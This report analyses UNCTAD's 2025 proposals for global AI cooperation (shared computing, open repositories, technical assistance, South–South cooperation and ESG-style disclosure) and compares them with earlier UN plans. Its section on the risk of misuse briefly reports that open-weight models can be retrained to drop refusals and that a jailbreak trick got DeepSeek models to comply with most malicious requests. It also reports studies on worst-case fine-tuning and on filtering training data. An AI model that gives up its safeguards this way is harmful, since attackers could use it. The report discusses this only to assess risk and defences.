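# UNCTAD's 2025 proposals for international cooperation on AI

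## UNCTAD, its 2025 report and the UN talks that came before it

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is the United Nations body that studies how trade, investment and technology affect developing countries. The UN General Assembly set it up in 1964, with headquarters in Geneva. In April 2025 it published its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, subtitled "Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development". Most of the report is about how AI affects productivity and jobs, and what a single government can do about those effects. The last chapter is about what countries could do together. In it, UNCTAD proposed, among other things, that countries share computing power for AI and that AI companies publish accounts of how their systems work and whom they affect.

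UNCTAD's role is mainly advisory. Its staff collect statistics, publish research and help developing countries review their technology policies. They also serve as secretariat to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN forum where governments discuss such policies. UNCTAD cannot pass laws or order a company to disclose anything, so its proposals take effect only if governments or companies choose to act on them. UNCTAD's staff wrote the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), and governments did not negotiate it line by line as they do a UN resolution. According to its overview, the report is meant to guide policymakers through the subject of AI and help them design policies for science, technology and innovation.

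The international proposals are in chapter V, UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025). There are five:

- a shared international facility for AI computing, on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly;
- public disclosure by AI companies, on the model of the environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports that many stock exchanges require;
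- open innovation, meaning shared data, code and AI models in connected public repositories;
- an AI centre and network to give developing countries technical help;
- closer cooperation among developing countries, which UN documents call South–South cooperation.

### The UN talks, 2021 to 2024

Most of this list would have been familiar to UN diplomats by April 2025. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNCTAD describes as the first global standard on AI ethics. The nonbinding recommendation sets out values, principles and suggested actions on which governments can base their laws. UNESCO also created a method for measuring how ready a country is for AI and an "ethical impact assessment" for weighing the benefits and risks of a particular system. The assessment resembles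 the reports that UNCTAD would later ask companies to publish.

The General Assembly followed with two resolutions in 2024, also non-binding. In March, it unanimously adopted one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The second, in July, was on international help for countries that want to build up their own AI skills and institutions, which the UN calls capacity-building.

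Meanwhile the Secretary-General had asked a group of outsiders for a fuller plan. His High-level Advisory Body on AI began work in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served as individuals, not as delegates of their governments or employers. Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared in September 2024 and contained seven recommendations:

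1. an international scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI each year;
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, with companies and civil society taking part;
3. an exchange where standards bodies would agree on definitions and find gaps in AI standards;
4. a network of capacity development centres offering training, computing power and data;
5. a global fund for AI;
6. a global framework for the data on which developers train AI models;
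7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the rest together.

The Advisory Body deliberately kept the plan light. It estimated that AI capacity-building needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of private AI investment in 2023. It also considered an international AI agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, but decided to wait because such powers might become necessary only if the risks grew more acute.

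UN member states responded within days, later in September 2024, by adopting the Pact for the Future and, with it, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In the Compact, as UNCTAD summarises it, they committed to creating the scientific panel and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. They also promised to develop open-source software, open data and open AI models, and to put more money into digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that other services run on, such as those for identity and payments. They asked the CSTD to form a working group on data governance and to report to the General Assembly in 2026, which gave UNCTAD, as the commission's secretariat, a direct part in the follow-up.

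The member states were more cautious about money. The Advisory Body had recommended a fund, but the member states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took that proposal into account, according to the text reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. He has since submitted them. The request commits nobody to pay, but three of UNCTAD's five proposals (the computing facility, the assistance centre and the shared repositories) would need funding every year.

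### What UNCTAD took over and what it added

The United Nations Advisory Body had made the CERN comparison seven months before UNCTAD, when it wrote of a "distributed-CERN" for AI, with computing centres spread across many countries and at least one or two in each region. UNCTAD's facility would be similarly spread out, but its goal is more ambitious. The Advisory Body called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. It wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", for example with small and medium-sized models that could train farmers in their own languages. UNCTAD wants its shared facility to support cutting-edge research and counterbalance the technology giants. This would cost far more, but chapter V contains no cost estimate and no counterpart to the Advisory Body's fund.

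UNCTAD's proposals on open resources also overlap heavily with the Advisory Body's. The Advisory Body had proposed a repository of AI models and curated data sets for development work, along with data trusts, which hold data on behalf of many parties. UNCTAD adds an emphasis on linking existing repositories through common standards and trusted hubs. The Advisory Body was more careful about the word "open", pointing out that openness in AI comes in degrees, since a company may release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but keep the training data secret. It warned of "open-washing" and wanted the scientific panel to coordinate work on a graded definition.

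The Advisory Body's network would connect training centres affiliated with the UN. UNCTAD's main addition on technical assistance is an existing model, the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help under the UN climate convention. On South–South cooperation, the Advisory Body had welcomed the prospect of countries sharing computing infrastructure. UNCTAD, which specialises in trade, goes further and suggests that developing countries include provisions on AI technology and services in their trade agreements.

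UNCTAD departs most from the earlier plan on company disclosure. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would require AI companies to publish regular reports on their systems. The Advisory Body came close twice, when it recommended common standards on where training data comes from and when, in discussing open models, it called data disclosure "essential" for understanding how a model performs and what legal risks it carries. UNCTAD proposes a reporting regime with impact assessments, audits and certification, which would be voluntary at first and mandatory once standards exist. Companies that failed to comply could face fines or limits on deploying particular systems. UNCTAD thus returns to enforcement, which the Advisory Body had postponed, though only governments could carry it out.

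### The diagnosis behind the proposals

UNCTAD bases its case on infrastructure, data and skills, which it says drive progress in AI and calls "leverage points". Chapter I, UNCTAD's *AI at the technology frontier* (2025), explains them. Infrastructure begins with electricity and internet access and extends to computing power, storage and fast networks. Developers use data to train and test models. Skills range from basic data literacy to the expertise needed to design algorithms.

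Infrastructure, data and skills reinforce one another. Cheaper and more powerful computing lets engineers process larger data sets. Larger and more varied data sets produce better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. Skilled people write better algorithms, which get more out of the same machines and data. A country with all three pulls ahead, and latecomers find it harder to catch up. Supplying only one may therefore achieve little. The United Nations Advisory Body had already written that compute without talent and data "is of no value". This is why the proposals cover all three: the shared facility addresses infrastructure, the open repositories address data, and the assistance centre and South–South cooperation address skills.

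Disclosure answers a separate worry, that a few companies control the technology. UNCTAD notes that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hold over two thirds of the world's cloud computing market. Of the people who earned doctorates in AI-related fields at North American universities, 21 per cent went to work in industry in 2004 and 70 per cent in 2020. In chapter I UNCTAD adds that just 100 companies made about 40 per cent of business investment in research and development in 2022. About half of them have their headquarters in the United States and 13 per cent in China, and no other developing country has any. (That last set of figures covers all industries, including drugs and cars, so it measures the concentration of corporate research in general.)

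UNCTAD argues that companies answer to shareholders and will not put social effects first unless someone outside the company makes them. Large countries can regulate these companies, but small countries often lack the expertise, and a company has little reason to bargain with a government whose market it doesn't need. UNCTAD concludes that small countries need common rules, and that existing international efforts are too fragmented and too dominated by rich countries to provide them.

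According to UNCTAD, industry worldwide spent over $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside the Department of Defense spent $1.5 billion and the European Commission spent $1.1 billion. The ratio is about 130 to 1, but it overstates the gap between private and public spending because the public total omits the Pentagon, the national budgets of EU members and all other governments. UNCTAD also puts Chinese state-backed support for AI-related firms at $210 billion over a decade. That averages $21 billion a year, about eight times the American and European sums together, though still far less than industry spent. The 2021 figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the investment boom that followed.

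### The 118 countries

UNCTAD's main evidence for fragmented governance is that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives. The count comes from the United Nations Advisory Body, which looked at these seven:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019);
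- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement on advanced AI (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023);
- the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024).

Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all seven. The 118 countries that took part in none include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

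The Advisory Body described its sample as "non-United Nations" initiatives, so it left out the UNESCO recommendation and both General Assembly resolutions, in which the 118 countries had a say. It also left out regional agreements, and it did not count a country as taking part just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Although the 118 countries were absent from the seven processes in the sample, which had overlapping memberships, they still had some part in AI governance.

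The UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* left out the qualifier "non-United Nations" and referred only to "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives". UNCTAD also left it out of chapter V. In the overview, UNCTAD dated the count to the end of 2024, although the Advisory Body had published it in September and the latest initiative in the sample was from May. UNCTAD restored the qualifier in its June 2025 policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*.

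Read correctly, the number still supports a narrower complaint, that most developing countries were not in the group that drafted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention. The UN texts that include all countries are not binding.

### Nvidia's 90 per cent

UNCTAD's figure for Nvidia's market share also needs to be treated with care. Developers train most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which UNCTAD calls "critical for large-scale computation". It writes that Nvidia has "a virtual monopoly", with 90 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2024. Its source is a market research firm's press release, *Q3’24 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -14.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2024), which counted 8.1 million graphics boards for personal computers, the cards that consumers buy to put in desktop machines. The 90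 per cent is Nvidia's share of these add-in boards, as the title of Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AIB Market Share Grows To 90% As Total GPU Shipments Declined* confirms.

So the 90 per cent figure is almost no use for judging AI data centres. It is a share of units, so a cheap desktop card counts as much as an expensive one, and it leaves out the AI chips that Google and Huawei design for themselves. Peddie mentioned data-centre boards only in a subheading, with a growth rate and no market share. Nvidia's share of the chips used for AI may well be similar, or it may be larger or smaller, but neither UNCTAD nor Peddie gives that figure. In its June 2025 brief, UNCTAD repeated its spending figures but replaced the 90 per cent with Nvidia's stock market value, which was more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024.

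## April 2025: shared computing, open resources and help between developing countries

UNCTAD treats the shortage of computing power as a gap in digital public infrastructure. Existing examples of such infrastructure include India's digital identity scheme, which covers more than a billion people, and the platform Togo used during the pandemic to pay social assistance to about 450,000 people within a week. In chapter V, UNCTAD extends the term to the fast networks, storage, data centres and high-performance computers that AI needs.

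Few countries can afford all this alone. One option is to rent computing and data on demand from cloud companies, and UNCTAD suggests that governments form public–private partnerships with these companies to supply local researchers and firms. Developing countries could also negotiate as a group, since together they would place a larger order. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for Latin American governments this way for decades. Joint bargaining needs no new buildings and could start quickly, but it would leave the buyers dependent on the same few suppliers.

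The other option is to build a shared facility, and UNCTAD proposes a "CERN for AI". Countries would pool money and expertise in it, and it would follow the principles of open science and open access. Its computers would sit in several centres in different countries, joined by high-speed networks, with common technical standards and security rules. Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups could all use it to experiment and develop technology together.

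UNCTAD describes the facility in three paragraphs. It doesn't give the cost or a formula for sharing it, and it doesn't name a host. It also doesn't say who could join, how the facility would choose between competing requests for computing time, or whether any uses would be prohibited.

### How far the CERN comparison holds

CERN's founders had to settle most of these questions before they could build anything. Under the laboratory's convention, member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote in the governing council. CERN may not do military work and must make its results public. Scientific committees judge which experiments go ahead.

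These rules suit particle physics better than they suit AI. No company competes with CERN to find new particles, and physicists can't get the collisions its largest collider produces anywhere else. AI chips are on general sale, so a shared facility would have to be cheaper or easier to use than a commercial cloud. The chips also age within a few years, while a collider can run for decades, so members would have to keep paying for replacements. Publishing everything is also less safe for a model that can find security holes in software than for measurements of the Higgs boson.

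UNCTAD points out that AI has one advantage, because computing is easier to spread over several sites than a collider. How much easier it is depends on the computing task.

Running a finished model is the simplest case because each request is independent. A user in Nairobi can send a request to any centre with a free machine and wait a fraction of a second longer for the answer. Adapting an existing model to a new language or task often requires only one server, as do many small experiments. A network of modest centres can handle thousands of such jobs at once without exchanging much data.

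Training a very large model from scratch is different because thousands of chips work on the same model. In the standard method, each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates changes to the model's weights. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 steps, that adds more than 18 days if the chips sit idle during each transfer. A link a tenth as fast would add about six months. Connections inside a data centre are far faster. Developers also split single layers of a model between neighbouring chips, which then have to exchange results many times within each step. At that rate, even the time light takes to travel through a long cable becomes a problem.

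Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that groups of chips could train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates, which cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality on the small language models tested. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. So distant centres can train a useful model together, but UNCTAD's facility would compete with companies that can use the same methods between sites and have far more chips at each one.

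### CERN's budget against the companies'

CERN's annual budget is about 1.4 billion Swiss francs, or less than $2 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, which is more than CERN's budget for a year.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. CERN's budget includes salaries and electricity, while the companies' capital spending covers buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses. The companies also use most of their data centres to serve customers, and only some to train new models. But no plausible correction closes a gap of more than 370 to 1. A facility with CERN's budget could not keep up with the leading companies in training the largest models. To counterbalance them, as UNCTAD hopes,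 it would need a budget many times larger.

The comparison is of little use for judging researchers' access, since most of them need far less computing power. If the facility spent $400 million on chips, at an assumed $50,000 each including servers and cabling, it would have 8,000, somewhat fewer than the Swiss supercomputer Alps. It could then give 500 research teams 16 chips each, all year round. Sixteen chips would be negligible next to a company's training cluster, but they would let a team that now has no steady access to computing do work it can't do today.

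### Arguments for and against a CERN for AI

Rebeca Grynspan, who headed UNCTAD when it published the proposal, has defended it as a way to widen access. According to eTrade for all, a partnership that UNCTAD leads, she said that "maybe we cannot reproduce the infrastructure needed for AI in every country" but that countries can share it if they come together.

Others want such a laboratory to build advanced AI itself. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose models under public control. It put the cost at more than €30 billion over the first three years, several times CERN's budget. The project would centre on Europe, where countries have more money and closer political ties than the potential members of UNCTAD's version.

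Ho and colleagues examined the idea in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) as a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them. They cautioned that countries without electricity, internet connections and trained people may gain little from access to a powerful model, and that an institution set up to spread powerful technology may also spread its dangerous uses. UNCTAD addresses the lack of skills by proposing an assistance centre alongside the facility. Its only provision for dangerous uses is a mention of "security protocols" in a sentence about connecting the centres.

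The case for a shared facility is therefore much stronger if its purpose is to provide access. The United Nations Advisory Body recommended something close to this in 2024, and the two examples in UNCTAD's footnotes have become roughly this kind of facility.

### ICAIN, the Swiss network

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is the closer of the two to UNCTAD's purpose. Switzerland launched it at Davos in January 2024 to give researchers, especially in developing countries, access to supercomputers. The founders include the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, the Swiss and Finnish supercomputing centres, a European research network and Data Science Africa, a non-profit that trains African data scientists. ETH Zurich (2024), one of the two institutes, listed the supercomputers Alps, in Switzerland, and LUMI, a European machine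 in Finland, among the network's resources. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that people describe ICAIN as a "CERN for AI".

UNCTAD wrote that ICAIN planned to be fully operational by early 2025. *ICAIN*, an undated page from the Finnish centre CSC, also describes this as a plan. By February 2026, ICAIN had started five pilot projects, according to Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre. Two are for agriculture in Africa, one to improve weather forecasts and the other to diagnose plant diseases early. In a third, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss institutes are working on language models for humanitarian work. The other two teach people about AI, one of them in farming communities in East Africa.

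For the weather project, Ciira wa Maina's team at a Kenyan university used a small amount of access to Alps to run GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. The errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as is typical for Europe. Maina told Russo that the model was trained on a global archive that doesn't always capture local African weather, and that the next step is to adapt it with regional data, which again takes a supercomputer. Before joining ICAIN, his team had talented people and good local data but had always lacked computing power. It also needed help from the Swiss centre's engineers to use a machine as large as Alps.

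ICAIN is still very different from CERN, whose member states vote on how the laboratory runs. ICAIN's founders, which include no African government, lend time on computers they already own, and a Kenyan laboratory has access because the Swiss centre agreed to provide it. The Swiss government's account, FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026), says that the network lets governments and researchers run AI systems "on their own terms", but borrowers can do this only as long as the lender keeps lending. Finland has separately offered to help South African researchers get time on LUMI, though there was no deal by the start of November 2026 (Whitehead, *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*, 2026).

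### RAISE, the European "CERN for AI"

UNCTAD's other example was a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which the European Commission's chief scientific advisers had suggested. The closest current equivalent is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission launched in November 2025. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, and Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) describes RAISE as how the Commission intends to keep that promise.

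RAISE connects existing laboratories and computers and has no building of its own. Its core is €107 million in research grants, an amount the four American companies invest in less than two hours. The EU set aside a further €600 million from its research programme for "gigafactories", large clusters of AI chips for companies and scientists.

When RAISE was launched, Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on AI, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". University groups that supported the plan also wanted more money for it. Critics also objected that researchers might not receive most of the grants until 2028 or 2029. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure" and noted that some fields need computing power while others need better data or more people. A global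 facility would face the same problems with many more members and without the EU's common budget.

RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). The Commission plans to develop it further under the EU budget for 2028–2034 (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). In October 2026 it opened the RAISE Hub, a website where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026).

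The same month, the Commission announced a scheme under which companies and foundations pledge computing, models, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia and Google DeepMind among the first donors. CERN is also involved, through a partnership with the French company Mistral to build a large AI model for physics. The European "CERN for AI" therefore relies partly on donations from the large technology companies that UNCTAD wants to counterbalance. It also serves European science, and UNCTAD cites the idea only as an example of a distributed design.

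### Open repositories

A country that can't train a large model may still be able to use and adapt one that someone else has released. This is the main practical argument for what UNCTAD calls open innovation. Maina's team, for example, could test GraphCast because Google DeepMind had published it.

UNCTAD says that open resources for AI already exist but are scattered. Most of the newer open data platforms belong to companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and each has its own standards and ways of managing data. A researcher who wants to combine data sets from several platforms must first check whether the formats match and what the licences allow. UNCTAD therefore proposes connecting the repositories through common definitions and protocols, so that users could find and combine data, code and models from different places. "Trusted hubs" would check quality and security. The proposal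 is modelled partly on the Human Genome Project and a shared collection of COVID-19 research.

In a more recent example, Swiss universities developed Apertus, a multilingual language model that the FDFA calls "fully open". According to the ITU, AI Singapore is working with ICAIN to use Apertus in developing AI for Southeast Asia, which spares AI Singapore the cost of training a model from scratch. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* adds that the Swiss designed the model to respect data rights and serve minority languages. Reusing a model in this way is more realistic for most developing countries than training a frontier model, although they still need local data and people who know how to adapt it.

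### The risk of misuse

Openness also helps people who want to do harm. The company behind a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the company can't take the copies back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described this problem three months before UNCTAD published chapter V. UNCTAD cites the report for a different point, that faster progress leaves less time to respond. Its discussion of openness mentions preventing "data misuse" and mitigating "potential risks" but doesn't cover what someone might do with a powerful open model.

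Later in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they had trained the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and in biology it did at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI used the result to support its decision to release gpt-oss. The finding is only weak evidence about the more capable open models released since.

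The safeguards on some open models were also weak to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

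Filtering a model's training data is one partial remedy. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the data before training a model. The filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the subject. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. UNCTAD's trusted hubs could ask for such filtering, or for misuse tests, before they list a model. They would have to do this before publication, because people who have already downloaded a model keep their copies after a hub removes it.

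The risk also varies widely between resources. Rainfall records or a model that recognises diseased cassava leaves would be of very little use to an attacker. Deciding whether to share is harder for the most capable general-purpose models. A policy that restricted only those models could keep most of the benefits of sharing, but UNCTAD does not distinguish between resources in this way.

### An AI centre on the climate model

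A ministry can use open files only if it has someone who can work with them. UNCTAD proposes providing technical help through an AI centre and network modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network.

The climate centre responds to requests from developing countries, which each government submits through an office it has appointed to deal with the centre. A request describes a problem, such as how to protect a stretch of coast or cut an industry's energy use. The centre's staff help define the task and then find experts to do the work, often from its network of companies, universities and other organisations. The country pays nothing for the help, which is usually worth up to $250,000 per request. The help may be a feasibility study, a draft policy or training, but the centre doesn't pay for large-scale construction.

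An AI version could, for example, help a health ministry write a contract for diagnostic software or check whether a model works in local languages. One advantage of the design is that governments choose the problems. UNCTAD suggests building on existing bodies, including an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices. In July 2026, representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed up to a capacity-building network with similar aims, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

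Funding has been the climate centre's weak point. Governments expected it to cost about $100 million over its first five years, but it has depended on voluntary contributions and grants, and its budget has typically been around $10 million a year. An independent review in 2017 found its services relevant but its funding insecure. UNCTAD recommends the model without mentioning these funding problems. The Advisory Body had estimated that AI capacity-building needs at least $350 million a year, about 35 times the climate centre's typical budget. If an AI centre had $10 million a year and no other costs, it could pay for 40 projects a year at $250,000 each, fewer than one for every three developing countries.

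### Cooperation among developing countries

Under UNCTAD's last set of measures, developing countries with stronger technology sectors would work with others in their region and share research centres, experts and training. These measures rely less on a new global body. UNCTAD notes that some of this cooperation has started. The BRICS group of emerging economies has a study group on AI, China has included AI in its cooperation plans with African countries, and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN has added AI to its joint science work.

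Its most detailed example is Artificial Intelligence for Development, a programme in Africa that supports four research networks, two university laboratories, two policy institutes in East Africa and a policy network in West Africa. The research is African, but the programme began with money from Canadian and Swedish aid agencies, so this kind of cooperation doesn't remove the need for outside funding, though it can give people in the region more say over how to spend it. African governments may also pool their own resources. In October 2026, Nigeria proposed that they share computing power (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). A month earlier, the EU had launched a supercomputing network with Latin America and the Caribbean (EuroHPC JU, 2026, *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI*).

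UNCTAD wants trade agreements to include AI provisions but doesn't draft any, and their effect would depend on their content. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has an article on AI that changes little, because it only requires them to endeavour to promote ethical frameworks. A stricter rule, in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, generally forbids governments to demand a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling its software, with an exception for regulators investigating a particular case. A developing country that copied this rule without a broad exception could find it harder to require the disclosure that UNCTAD recommends elsewhere in the same chapter.

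Countries could also cooperate within a single sector. UNCTAD picks agriculture, where CGIAR, an international research partnership, already works on crops and farming in developing countries. CGIAR could use AI to detect pests and diseases, predict yields and decide when to irrigate. Neighbouring countries often grow the same crops and face the same pests, so they can pool photographs and field records and may be able to share a model. Most of these tasks need only modest computing power. These countries also hold agricultural data that the technology companies lack.

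## April 2025: disclosure by AI companies, and the rules made since

Four of UNCTAD's five proposals aim to bring AI to countries that lack it. The other, on disclosure, asks AI companies, especially those with large systems, to account publicly for their effects. UNCTAD wants this because it considers the industry's own bodies too narrow to keep these companies in check. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, works on safety practices but involves only a handful of large corporations.

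A company would first assess its system's effects on the environment, employment, human rights, safety and inclusion, both before and after deployment. In its June 2025 brief, UNCTAD added the energy and water that AI models and data centres consume. The company would also need a plan to support any workers likely to lose out. It would publish reports on how the system makes decisions, how it collects and uses data, and how the company keeps it fair. Auditors would check the assessments and reports, and a company that met the standard could earn a certificate. Fines and limits on deployment would come last, once reporting had moved from voluntary to mandatory.

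UNCTAD also warns against overregulation. Large firms can afford compliance staff, while small ones may have to take the money from product development, so UNCTAD wants support for small firms, especially in developing countries. It wants governments to update the requirements regularly and to consult civil society, academics and the workers who will use the systems. It doesn't set a size below which a company would be exempt, or say who would appoint the auditors. Governments could discuss common requirements at the AI for Good summit, the CSTD, the Global Dialogue or the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation, though none of these can bind a company.

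### What a developer would file

Suppose a company has trained a language model that it plans to sell to hospitals, banks and the public. UNCTAD's steps are clear enough to apply to this case, though UNCTAD does not give such an example.

The environmental part of the first assessment is mostly arithmetic. If 20,000 chips ran for 90 days and each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, training used about 65 gigawatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly 26,000 tonnes. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard, has one method based on the local grid and another based on the clean power a company has bought under contract, which might give a figure of zero. The protocol asks companies to report both figures.

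Water use is harder to compare because Meta is the only one of the four largest American data-centre companies that counts the water used to generate its electricity, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, calculated from Meta's 2025 figures that this indirect use was about 24 times the water its data centres used directly. If that ratio held for the example, a developer that left out indirect use would report about one twenty-fifth of the total. Peter Gleick, who co-founded a water research institute, told Axios it was "probably not totally fair" to hold companies accountable for this water.

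For safety, the developer would file test results, such as how often the model gave usable help with a cyberattack. Many such tests exist, but no international standard sets the score a model needs before release. For inclusion, the developer could report error rates by language, but someone would have to choose which languages to cover. A human rights assessment would be mostly prose, describing, for example, who might be wrongly refused a loan and how they could appeal.

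AI's effect on employment has no agreed measure. A developer can't know how many people a bank will dismiss after buying its model, and the bank may not know either. UNCTAD points to a job impact assessment tool from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Developers use it to work through questions about workers, but it doesn't produce a number that an auditor could check.

The public report would describe the training data and the tests. UNCTAD also wants it to cover "algorithmic decision-making processes", which are easier to describe for a credit-scoring formula than for a language model. Researchers still can't fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers, so a developer could describe honestly how it built a model without being able to explain why the model refused a patient's request.

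Some months after release, the developer would repeat the assessment with data on actual use, complaints and accidents. An auditor could compare the electricity figure with meter readings and rerun some of the safety tests. On jobs, the auditor could check only that the developer had followed its own procedure. If the developer had hidden a failed test, a regulator might fine it, or bar the model from hospitals until the developer fixed the fault.

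### How ESG reporting became mandatory

ESG reporting also began as a voluntary practice. In 2000 the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit organisation, issued guidelines for companies reporting on their social and environmental effects. Investors began to ask for the figures, and stock exchanges and governments then turned parts of the guidelines into rules. Hong Kong's exchange went through the stages UNCTAD envisages. It issued a voluntary guide in 2012, began moving it to comply or explain in 2016 and made some items mandatory in 2020.

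"Comply or explain" comes from a British committee on corporate governance that Adrian Cadbury chaired in 1992. A company can depart from the code if it says so and gives its reasons, and shareholders then judge whether the reasons are good enough. This suits a field where one rule won't fit every firm. An AI developer could, for instance, stay within the rules without describing its training data if it explained that a lawsuit was pending.

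This approach is weak because a company can give very little explanation. In *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations. Shareholders also have little reason to object if the harm falls on someone else, which is what worries UNCTAD.

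### What the evidence on ESG shows

Investors often rely on agencies that turn a company's ESG information into a rating. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For credit ratings it is above 0.9. The researchers then sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out why the ratings differed. Differences in measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in what the agencies covered accounted for 38 per cent, and differences in the weight they gave each category for 6 per cent.

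An AI certificate would have the same problem, particularly for jobs and human rights. UNCTAD's best reply is that it wants common standards before reporting becomes mandatory, and that ratings can differ even when the underlying figures are sound. But more disclosure alone is not enough. In *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022), Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, because there was more to interpret.

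The evidence that disclosure changes what companies do is more encouraging. In *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (2021), Christensen, Hail and Leuz reviewed the research on such rules and concluded that they can change companies' behaviour, though much depends on the standards and on enforcement. One of the clearest cases is a 2010 American law that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already on a government website. Christensen and other colleagues found that, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report to investors, safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent. In Britain, listed companies have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that affected companies cut emissions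 by about 8 per cent compared with similar European ones.

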